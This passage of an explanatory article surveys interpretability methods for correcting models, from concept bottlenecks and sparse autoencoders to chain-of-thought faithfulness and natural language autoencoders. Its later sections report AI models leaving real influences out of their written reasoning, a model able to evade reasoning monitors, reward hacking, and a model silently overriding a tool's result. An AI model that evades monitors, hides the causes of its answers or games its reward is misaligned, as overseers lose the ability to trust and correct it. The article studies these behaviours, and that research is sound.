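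The replies stay in the conversation history, and the language model's weights never change. An instruction such as "ignore concepts about bird size" can therefore guide later answers in the same conversation, but a new conversation starts without it.

He, Zhu and colleagues first measured accuracy without any corrections.

| Task | Ordinary network | Standard bottleneck model | Chat-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
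| 200 bird species | 82.5% | 75.2% | 81.5% |
| 50 kinds of animal | 95.3% | 92.3% | 96.4% |
| 5 types of white blood cell | 99.7% | 98.8% | 98.6% |

On birds, Chat-CBM recovered most of the accuracy lost to the bottleneck. Part of the gain came from the class descriptions, which the standard model didn't have. With a smaller language model, adding the descriptions raised accuracy from 73.8% to 80.1%.

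On the blood cells, correcting concepts improved Chat-CBM but did little for the standard model, which the researchers attribute to leakage. Chat-CBM's language model receives only words, so it can't use small differences between scores. But this also leaves it with less information when the list of concepts is incomplete.

For datasets without concept labels, a second language model simulated the user, choosing one concept to emphasise, remove or add at each step. Within five steps, Chat-CBM outperformed standard bottleneck models trained on all the data. But the simulated user knew the correct class and could pick hints that pointed to it, and a real user who already knew the class would have little need for the classifier.

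### Language models with a concept layer

Other developers build the bottleneck into a language model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest example here, Steerling-8B, a model with about eight billion weights from the company Guide Labs. Its concept layer sits between the main body of the network and the part that scores each possible word. A word's score is an exact sum of contributions, so a user can see how much each concept added. She can correct an output by turning a concept up or down, without retraining the model. If she left that setting in place, it would also affect later text, much like a changed weight in a bird classifier.

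No suitable list of concepts existed for text in general, so the company built one. Its software extracted hundreds of millions of descriptive tags from documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts. A model trained as an annotator then labelled over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

The concept layer accounts for 4% of the model's weights. According to Madsen and colleagues, Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. Its shorter training may explain some of the gap. In separate experiments, they compared models with and without the concept layer and found that it reduced performance slightly, by an amount that didn't grow as models got larger. These are the company's own measurements.

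Even 33,000 concepts can't cover everything a text might contain, so the model also has an unnamed part. Madsen and colleagues report that larger models base more of their predictions on the named concepts. A user who turns down a named concept can't change what the unnamed part still contributes.

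## Can nameable concepts be found and removed in an ordinary network?

Researchers can often find a nameable concept inside a network that wasn't designed around concepts, and removing it can correct the network's decisions. In the clearest demonstration, they examined 67 internal features of a classifier and switched off 55, after which it largely stopped relying on gender, without any added labels. However, current tools capture only part of what a network computes, and simpler methods often work as well when the user already knows which concept to look for.

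### Testing for a suspected concept

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018) introduced concept activation vectors in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. The method lets a person define a concept by example and measure whether a trained network is sensitive to it. To test whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras:

1. The person collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
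2. The network processes both sets, and the software records the activations at one layer.
3. The software fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations. The direction in which its score for "striped" rises fastest is the concept activation vector.
4. For each photograph of a zebra, the software calculates how fast the "zebra" score would change if the activation moved slightly in that direction.

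The last step multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results:

sensitivity = (gradient of the class score with respect to the activation) · (concept activation vector)

Suppose the email program is a network whose activation has two numbers, and the vector for "from Bob" is (0.6, 0.8). The "sports" score rises by 2 for each unit of the first number and falls by 0.5 for each unit of the second. The score's sensitivity to "from Bob" is 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, so making the message more like Bob's would raise its "sports" score.

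The concept's overall score is the share of a class's examples with positive sensitivity. If 90 of 100 sports messages have positive sensitivity, the score is 0.9. The score counts only the direction of the effect, so a concept with a small positive effect on every example scores higher than one with a large positive effect on only half of them. Even two random sets of pictures produce a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure with many random sets and rejected concepts whose scores didn't reliably differ from those of random pictures.

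They also tried the method on a network that graded diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The network often graded mild cases as moderate. The scores suggested that this was because, in mild cases, it was sensitive to a type of blood-vessel damage that doctors associate with a higher grade. A doctor who saw the results said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less importance in mild cases, but the method offered no way to do this.

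The examples also have to isolate the concept. If every message the user picks to illustrate "from Bob" is about hockey, the vector will partly represent hockey. And she has to already suspect that the model relies on the sender, since the method tests only the concepts she proposes.

### Why single neurons can be hard to read

One could look for unsuspected faults by checking which inputs make each neuron (a single number in the network's activations) large. Early studies found many polysemantic neurons, which respond to apparently unrelated things. A well-known one in an image network responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

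The leading explanation has been superposition. According to this hypothesis, a network that needs more features than it has neurons gives each feature a direction, meaning a particular combination of neurons, and lets the directions overlap. Suppose one layer of the email network has two neurons but represents three features:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey | 1 | 0 |
| From Bob | −0.5 | 0.87 |
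| Deadline | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer can measure a feature by multiplying the activation by that feature's row, adding up the results and setting negative totals to zero. A message that only mentions hockey has the activation (1, 0). The total is 1 for hockey and −0.5 for each of the other two features, which becomes zero, so all three measurements are correct. If the message is also from Bob, the activation is the sum of the two rows, (0.5, 0.87), and both features measure about 0.5. If all three features are present, their rows sum to zero and none of them can be detected.

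Representing more concepts than there are neurons works well only when those concepts rarely occur together. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an example in which two neurons represent five concepts, and "dog" and "heart" together might look like "apple".

In the email example, no neuron stands for Bob. Setting neuron 2 to zero would give messages from Bob and messages about deadlines the same activation, (−0.5, 0). To make the network ignore the sender, the user would have to remove a direction instead of a neuron.

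### Splitting activations into features

A sparse autoencoder searches for such directions without anyone proposing a concept. It is a second network that approximates each activation of the first as a sum:

activation = baseline + f₁ × direction 1 + f₂ × direction 2 + … + remainder

Each f is the strength of one internal feature, and most are zero for any given input. The autoencoder can have far more directions than the activation has numbers. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used 64 times as many. The reconstruction is everything except the remainder, and training usually minimises

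loss = (distance between activation and reconstruction)² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term rewards accurate reconstructions. The second makes each feature costly, which pushes most strengths to zero. λ sets the balance between them.

The second term also introduces errors. If a feature's direction doesn't overlap with any other's and its true strength is a, the loss is lowest when the autoencoder records a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.2, it records a strength of 1 as 0.9 and drops any feature weaker than 0.1.

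The penalty can also merge concepts. Suppose hockey and Bob always occur together in the autoencoder's training messages. Representing them separately takes two features of strength 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. A single feature for "hockey message from Bob", in the direction (0.5, 0.87), reconstructs the same activation with half the penalty. A person reading the features would then find no separate "from Bob" feature to remove. Training the autoencoder on more varied messages makes this less likely.

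The loss doesn't refer to concepts, so a person or a language model has to name the features afterwards, usually by reading the passages in which a feature is strongest and guessing what they share. Marks and colleagues also checked which words became more or less likely when they switched a feature off. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) reported that the method extracted many interpretable features from a small one-layer language model.

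A feature's name is a hypothesis about what the feature represents. Researchers can test it by asking someone who has only the name to predict which new passages will activate the feature, or by intervening on the feature and checking whether the output changes as the name suggests. Marks and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate how interpretable features and neurons were, and features scored significantly higher. Good ratings don't prove that the network has learned the named concept, since autoencoders can find interpretable features even in networks with random weights. This may be because such networks preserve some of the patterns in their input.

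### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues used these features to repair a classifier with a method called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). The classifier decided whether a short biography described a professor or a nurse. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the profession perfectly. Methods that give more weight to rare examples can't help here, because the data contained no exceptions.

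The classifier was a linear model that used the activations of Pythia-70M, a language model with about 70 million weights. The researchers first looked for the features that affected its answers:

effect of a feature = loss with the feature set to zero − normal loss

Measuring this directly would mean running the classifier again for every feature in every biography. Instead, they estimated it by averaging the loss's gradient at ten points between the feature's strength and zero, multiplying that average by the strength, and reversing the sign. Averaging over several points can detect a dependence that the gradient at a single point would miss, such as the S-shaped response to the sender in the earlier discussion of gradient penalties.

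The search produced 67 features. For each one, the researchers looked at the passages from a general text collection that activated it most and at the words it made more likely. They judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, including features that promoted words associated with women in biographies of women, and set those 55 to zero whenever the classifier ran. In an optional last step, they trained the edited classifier further on the same one-sided data.

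The test set had equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses, so the predictions of a classifier that ignores gender would match gender 50% of the time.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
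| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features removed, chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The averages imply that the original classifier was right about 99% of the male professors and female nurses but only about 24% of the male nurses and female professors. After SHIFT and further training, these figures were about 95% and 91%. The repair somewhat reduced accuracy on biographies like those in the training data, much as the sugar beet classifier became less accurate on the original images. The further training didn't bring back the dependence on gender, because the 55 features stayed switched off.

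The other rows help explain why the method worked. Concept bottleneck probing, which classified each biography by how similar its activation was to a set of concept vectors, also needed no balanced labels, but it removed less of the dependence on gender. In two other comparisons, the researchers used the balanced data's gender labels to choose the 55 features, or the 55 neurons, that contributed most to predicting gender. The features people chose by reading did as well on average as those chosen with labels, and better on the worst group. Removing neurons was much less effective. The researchers also planned to have a person choose the neurons, but gave up because almost none were interpretable.

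SHIFT comes close to letting a person say "ignore the sender", since she judges which reasons are relevant. She doesn't need a dataset in which sender and topic disagree, and she needn't know about the fault before she reads the features. But Marks and colleagues had planted the gender bias and judged the features themselves, so they knew what they might find. They also tested SHIFT on only a small model and two professions.

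### Automating the judgement

Later work turned SHIFT into a way of comparing autoencoders. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the human reader with a language model that judged which features were irrelevant. They scored each repair by how far it closed the gap to a classifier trained on balanced data:

score = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

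SHIFT without further training would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86, on the original experiment's profession figures. Karvonen and colleagues found that the test could distinguish between autoencoders with different designs and settings. They devised a second test with more classes, in which removing one class's features should impair recognition of only that class.

*SAEBench* (2025), a later collection of tests, chooses the features by their effect on a classifier trained to detect the unwanted concept. This makes the test easier to repeat but requires labels for that concept. The test can therefore measure how cleanly an autoencoder isolates gender, but it provides little evidence of whether anybody would have noticed that gender was the problem.

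### Making a change permanent

SHIFT doesn't change the language model's weights, so it has to intervene every time the classifier runs. Steering has the same limitation. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) extracts a concept's direction by fitting a predictor to activations from prompts with and without the concept. The method finds the direction in which the predictor's output changes most, then refits the predictor with more emphasis on that direction. Adding the final direction to a model's activations steers it towards the concept. In tests on hundreds of concepts, newer and larger models were easier to steer, and steering sometimes improved performance more than ordinary prompting did.

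Changing a network's weights makes a correction last. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) did this with image classifiers in *Editing a Classifier by Rewriting Its Prediction Rules*. Two of their edits needed only one example each. The first made a network process snow as if it were road, which corrected mistakes about vehicles in snowy scenes. The second made a network treat the written word "iPod" as a blank area, so that a label stuck on an object would no longer cause it to report an iPod.

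The idea is easiest to follow in a layer that multiplies its input by a table of weights, W. Suppose snow produces the input k and the desired output is v, the one that road produces. The simplest change that achieves this is

new W = W + (v − Wk) × kᵀ / (k · k)

where kᵀ is k written as a row. The new weights turn k into exactly v. For any other input j, the output shifts by (v − Wk) × (k · j) / (k · k). An input that has nothing in common with k is unaffected, but one that overlaps with it by half shifts half as far. Santurkar and colleagues used a more careful version that takes into account which inputs the layer commonly receives. The formula also explains the main risk: if the input for "snow" overlaps with the input for "white dog", the edit changes how the network processes white dogs.

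The edit requires the person to say what should replace the concept. When there is no obvious replacement, one can stop the network from learning to use the concept at all. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) proposed such a method in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. If d is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1, they replace each activation h during fine-tuning with

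h − (h · d) × d

During training, the part of the activation that lies along a concept's direction d can be removed. These directions can come from a sparse autoencoder. With that part missing, using the concept can't reduce the loss, so the loss doesn't push the model to rely on it more. After training, the model runs without the removal.

They applied this to a language model they fine-tuned on code with security flaws. Such training can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Removing directions that a person had linked to the harmful behaviour made these answers about ten times rarer without reducing performance on the coding task. As with SHIFT, they didn't change the training data.

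Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, extend this kind of control to training on human preferences, in which people choose the better of two responses. Their software uses autoencoder features to list the concepts that distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones, and the user decides which of these the model shouldn't learn. One of the methods they describe changes the reward, the number that training tries to increase:

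corrected reward = reward − λ × concept score

Suppose two answers are equally useful but people preferred the more flattering one, so its reward is 1 and the other's is 0. If their flattery scores are 2 and 0 and λ is 0.5, both corrected rewards are 0, and training no longer favours the more flattering answer.

Bhalla and colleagues tested several methods by planting traits such as overconfidence and excessive formality in the training data of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion weights. Altering the data for only 5% of prompts was enough to teach the model each trait. Correcting the reward substantially reduced the traits. So did steering the model towards a trait during training, which leaves it less to learn. A third method was to add a prompt asking for the trait during training and leave it out afterwards. The model can then link the trait to the request. Filtering out individual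 words was less reliable for traits that affect a whole response.

A permanent change to behaviour doesn't prove the concept is gone. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined language models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

### What an autoencoder misses

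The remainder in the autoencoder's equation has no name, and a person who reads features can't inspect it. In the models that Marks and colleagues used, it accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in activations. When they removed the remainders from the stream of activations that runs through every layer, the language model became much worse at a grammar task. So a user could delete every feature about Bob, and traces of his name could still affect the result through the remainder.

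*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) argued that the measure papers usually reported, the increase in loss, understated how much autoencoders' errors harm a language model. Bushnaq estimated that replacing a model's activations at a single layer with the reconstructions of the best autoencoders at the time would make it predict text only about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. The increase in loss looks small, but an increase from 1.5 to 2.0 represents a much greater drop in ability than one from 4.5 to 5.0. His estimate relied on extrapolation and concerns autoencoders from 2024.

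A feature's name can also be wrong for new data. The strongest examples show only what the feature responds to most in the text that someone searched. A user who names a feature "hockey" after reading winter messages may find in summer that it responds to any team sport. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) cites earlier findings that automated explanations of neurons often fit poorly and that a neuron's explanation can change with the dataset. The safest check for a correction is to switch the feature off and look at every decision that changes.

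### When simpler methods do as well

Sparse autoencoders take a lot of computation to train, so researchers have compared them with methods that need less. One of these subtracts the average activation of examples without a concept from the average of examples with it, which gives a concept direction in a single step.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) included this method in *AxBench*, which tests how well techniques detect a concept in text and steer a language model towards it. The difference of averages was best at detection. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Autoencoders weren't competitive at either task. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that classifiers built on autoencoder features had no consistent advantage over classifiers built directly on activations.

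Critics of the field now routinely cite this result. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary hosted by Stanford, cites it alongside the complaint that advanced interpretability methods are often no better than simple data analysis.

Both comparisons began with a known concept, for which researchers had examples or a description. They are therefore relevant to a user who already knows that she wants the program to ignore the sender. If she can collect messages from Bob and from other people, she probably doesn't need an autoencoder to find the direction. The comparisons are less relevant to the user for whom Marks and colleagues designed SHIFT, who has no particular concept in mind and wants a list of candidates, which a method that needs examples of the unwanted concept can't provide.

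### Are most neurons readable after all?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had turned away from neurons too soon. He works at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of networks, and co-wrote some of the research that made superposition the leading explanation. His working hypothesis is now that most neurons track one main concept and that what looked like arbitrary mixtures usually have a common theme.

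Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron that responds to cats and cars. He says it detects V shapes, such as a cat's pointed face or the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

Cammarata proposes that neurons acquire such ranges by starting with one meaning and extending it. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", in which "i" is never followed directly by "y". In this account, a neuron groups features because the network treats them as similar, whereas superposition would group them because they rarely occur together.

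Researchers had long used the image network that contained the V-shape neuron as an example of a network that was hard to read. Cammarata also retrained this network, with a different architecture but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer had been interpretable, compared with 99% to 100% in the new version. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in smaller networks covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular types of car. Superposition would predict that smaller networks mix more unrelated things.

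Cammarata's main evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. It counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron's range separately, as two "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. He warns that the figures depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the audit includes. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines.

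In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. The blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that this isn't a like-for-like comparison with the 90% figure. A closer comparison is Cammarata's current estimate, reported by Hindustan Times, that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. But the rise from 1.7% to 70% also reflects changes in tools and standards, as well as in understanding.

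Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He also doubts that naming neurons one by one guarantees a full account, because a neuron that looks harmless might combine with others to contribute to something harmful.

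Two studies published in November 2026 tested parts of the argument more systematically. One, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-wrote, examined neurons in the feed-forward layers of a newer Qwen model. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero increased the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single function or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some were genuinely polysemantic.

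Tigges and colleagues then used AI agents to describe each neuron and gave the descriptions to another model. With these, the model could distinguish passages that a neuron would respond to from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because a description such as "ice hockey" separates hockey reports from random text even if the neuron responds to every sport. A harder test was to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each word. When a neuron was switched off, substituting these predictions for its strong activations repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitution could have repaired.

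In the other study, Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output. One neuron makes the word "John" more likely in two questions with little in common, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In their second paper, neurons steered language models about as well as methods that require training, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

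*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features. This conflicts with the grammar experiments of Marks and colleagues, where fewer than 100 autoencoder features and remainders explained most of a language model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. The disagreement may partly come from different definitions of "neuron". Marks and colleagues counted every number in an activation, whereas Arora and colleagues counted only the units inside feed-forward layers.

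If Cammarata is largely right, a person could repair a classifier as in SHIFT without first training an autoencoder. The remainder would also be less of a problem, because neurons are part of the network rather than an approximation of it. But a readable neuron may not match the concept the user wants to remove. Switching off the V-shape neuron to stop a network from relying on pool tables would also affect how it recognises cats. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so deleting one neuron for "Bob" might not make the email program ignore him.

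## Can a model say truthfully what it is computing?

Language models can describe truthfully only part of what they compute. They produce fluent accounts of their own processing, and experiments have confirmed some of these, but a fluent account can also be false. Anyone who wants to correct a model based on its account has to test the account first.

Suppose the email program is a language model that reads each message and replies with the name of a folder. It files Bob's deadline message under "sports", and the user wants to know why. She could have the program write out its reasoning before it names the folder, ask it for its reason afterwards, or use a second model to describe the program's activations in English. Any of these would be quicker than inspecting features or neurons one at a time and guessing what each represents.

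### Reasoning written before the answer

Many language models write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. Models that do this get more questions right, and the steps read like an explanation. But a model can reach the right answer without relying on the steps it has written.

Researchers test for this by planting a cause they control. In the email program, they might add the line "Suggested folder: sports" to a work message. If the program answers "work" without the line and "sports" with it, the line must have caused the change. If the written reasoning mentions only the phrase "game plan" in the message, it has left out the real cause. Models can follow such hints without mentioning them, as Turpin and colleagues found in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) and Chen and colleagues found in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*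 (2025).

Another test is to change the model's reasoning. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes experiments by Lanham and colleagues (2023) that cut a chain of thought short or inserted errors into it. The answer often stayed the same, so it hadn't depended on the missing or altered steps.

These tests can show that a model's account is unfaithful, but they can't prove that it is faithful. A model might mention every hint the testers planted and still leave out an influence they didn't plant, such as Bob's name.

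Companies also monitor models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and this may be getting harder. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well it could monitor its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, this way, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI also found that the model could evade its monitors, though largely in tests that instructed it to.

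### Asking for the reason afterwards

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons not to rely on follow-up questions to find out why a model made a decision. The model can reread the whole message and work out a reason that played no part in the decision, and it may also answer dishonestly.

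People also sometimes give false explanations of their own choices. Šekrst and Geld cite a 2005 experiment by Johansson and colleagues, who asked participants to choose the more attractive of two faces and then sometimes secretly swapped the photographs. Many participants didn't notice and gave reasons for a choice they had never made. The experimenters could tell these explanations were false because they had a separate record of the original choice.

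One can test a program's explanation by checking whether it helps to predict the program's next answers. If the email program gives "game plan" as its reason, deleting that phrase should change the folder it chooses, and replacing Bob's name should not. *Would this change your answer?*, by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, applies this check on a large scale. For each unusual behaviour of a language model, an investigator makes various edits to the prompt and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. For example, one model misstated the range of a function, and renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changed how often this happened.

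*Would this change your answer?* (2026) converts these results into claims that a particular edit changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15, which leaves out borderline cases. Suppose the email program files a message under "sports" in 90% of runs. The claim about Bob's name is true if replacing the name lowers this rate to 20%, and the claim about "deadline" is false if deleting the word lowers it only to 80%. The false claims are plausible, because the investigator thought each edit was promising enough to try. A useful explanation should help a reader tell the true claims from the false ones.

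Experiments on introspection test whether a model can report something about its activations that its input doesn't reveal. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey added the direction for a chosen concept to a model's activations. The experimenter knows the concept and can easily check the model's report. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' summary, models can sometimes report the concept. Even a correct report wouldn't reveal what the concept does. If the email program reported that "Bob" was active, its user wouldn't know whether Bob's name had determined the program's choice of folder.

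### Training a model to answer questions about activations

Fine-tuning makes models considerably better at describing activations. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt begin a conversation with a known instruction, such as one to bring up quantum mechanics, and record the resulting activations. They then train a model to answer questions about those activations, such as how the assistant is engaging the user, with the correct answers based on the instruction. Researchers often call a model trained this way an activation oracle. Others have trained models to explain their own computations or to predict how a fine-tuned model will behave.

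Such training works only where researchers already know what the activations contain, so answers about anything else depend on generalisation. An oracle might also guess from the question alone, for example by answering "yes" when asked whether a model has represented the user as Russian. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of a question shifted scores by about 10% in either direction. One oracle answered a question about bypassing electronic locks with an unrelated story about memorable brand names.

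Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* that researchers also disagree about how much these answers reveal beyond the input text. If an oracle just works out from the activations that the message came from Bob, the user could have learned that by reading the message.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

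In May 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, introduced the natural language autoencoder, a method for reading activations that needs no questions or known answers. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it compresses each activation into a passage of English instead of a list of features. It consists of two models, an activation verbaliser and an activation reconstructor, both made from copies of the model under study.

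1. The original model processes some text, and software records its activation at one layer for one token.
2. The verbaliser receives this activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes four or five short passages about it.
3. The reconstructor reads only those passages and produces an activation. It is a copy of the original model that stops at the layer where the software recorded the activation.
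4. Training adjusts both models to bring the reconstruction closer to the original.

The loss is

loss = average of (distance between activation and reconstruction)²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent, while the verbaliser learns by trial and error. Suppose the verbaliser writes two descriptions of the activation for one of Bob's messages. "An email about hockey" gives a squared distance of 0.4, and "an email from Bob about hockey" gives 0.1. The second description gets a higher reward because its distance is smaller, so training makes similar descriptions more likely.

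The loss does not require the verbaliser to write readable English. The two models could develop a private code, or the verbaliser could copy out the original text. In early experiments, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a "warm start". Another Claude model reads short pieces of text and writes what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. During the main training, a penalty keeps the verbaliser close to this initial style.

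Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure progress by the fraction of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − loss / average of (distance between activation and mean activation)²

A reconstructor that ignored the description and always produced the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the average squared distance from the mean is 0.5, a loss of 0.325 gives a score of 0.35 and a loss of 0.15 gives 0.7. The warm start typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

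The method takes a lot of computation. For an open model with 27 billion weights, the main training took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Each description is also hundreds of tokens long, so describing every token of a long document is impractical.

### Editing the description to change the answer

A person can edit a description and use the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues demonstrated this on Claude Opus 4.6 with a rhyming couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit". Descriptions of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned rabbits, which suggested that it had prepared the rhyme by then.

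The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout a description, along with related words such as "carrots", which became "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other, leaving a direction that represented the edit. Then they added this direction to the model's activation at the line break:

new activation = activation + strength × (length of activation) × (edit direction scaled to length 1)

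At high enough strength, "rabbit" disappeared and the line often ended in "mouse" or "house", as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". This succeeded about half the time. Other completions were less coherent, including one about a mouse in the house of a cat. The researchers suggest that the plan might matter more at a different layer, be spread over several tokens, or be reconstructed imperfectly.

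The edit to the rhyme is a correction made in words, but like other steering, it affects only the run in which someone applies it.

In another experiment, the model's instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. This made odd answers more common than steering in a random direction did. The edit didn't mention the new answer, so it can't have worked just by promoting a word it contained. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

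### Using descriptions to find a fault

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, even before the user mentioned vodka. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The same pattern appeared in four more conversations, with Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish.

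The model seemed to treat faint cues as signs of the user's "real" language. The researchers suspected that some of its training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched. They had used the descriptions to diagnose the problem, but a lasting fix would still require changing the training data.

In another case, Opus 4.6 used a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own result. The researchers confirmed this by tracing which internal features had contributed to the answer.

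Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more systematic test. Researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers, which led to odd habits such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An AI investigator then had to find the motive behind these habits without access to the training data. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other tools.

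### Invented details

Descriptions often contain plainly false details. For the couplet about the carrot, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant throughout training, even though the reconstructions improved.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for patterns in these errors by having another model check each claim against the original text. Claims about the general theme were more often correct than claims about specific details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description correctly identified the subject but named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read descriptions for recurring themes and try to confirm what they find by other methods.

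They also checked whether the verbaliser and reconstructor had developed a hidden code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French only slightly reduced the variance explained, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Another check was to remove one claim at a time and measure how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing a true claim worsened it more on average than removing a false one, but the results varied too much to show whether any particular claim was true. All of these claims were about the text the model had read. A reader can check whether a message mentions hockey, but can't check whether that mention led the model to choose the folder it did.

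### A description can identify an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction is the wrong test of an explanation. To rebuild an activation, a description only has to distinguish it from others, even if the description is wrong about what the activation does. Their example is a state that is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately". A description of it might include the claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news, or that it is estimating the reader's social class. If the words about apologies are enough to identify the activation, adding either claim might not change the reconstruction score.

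For the email program, one description might be "a message from Bob about a deadline, which belongs in sports because of the sender", and another might end "because of the deadline". Both identify the message. The two endings could produce slightly different reconstructions, and the description whose reconstruction was closer to the original activation would score higher, whether or not it gave the true cause.

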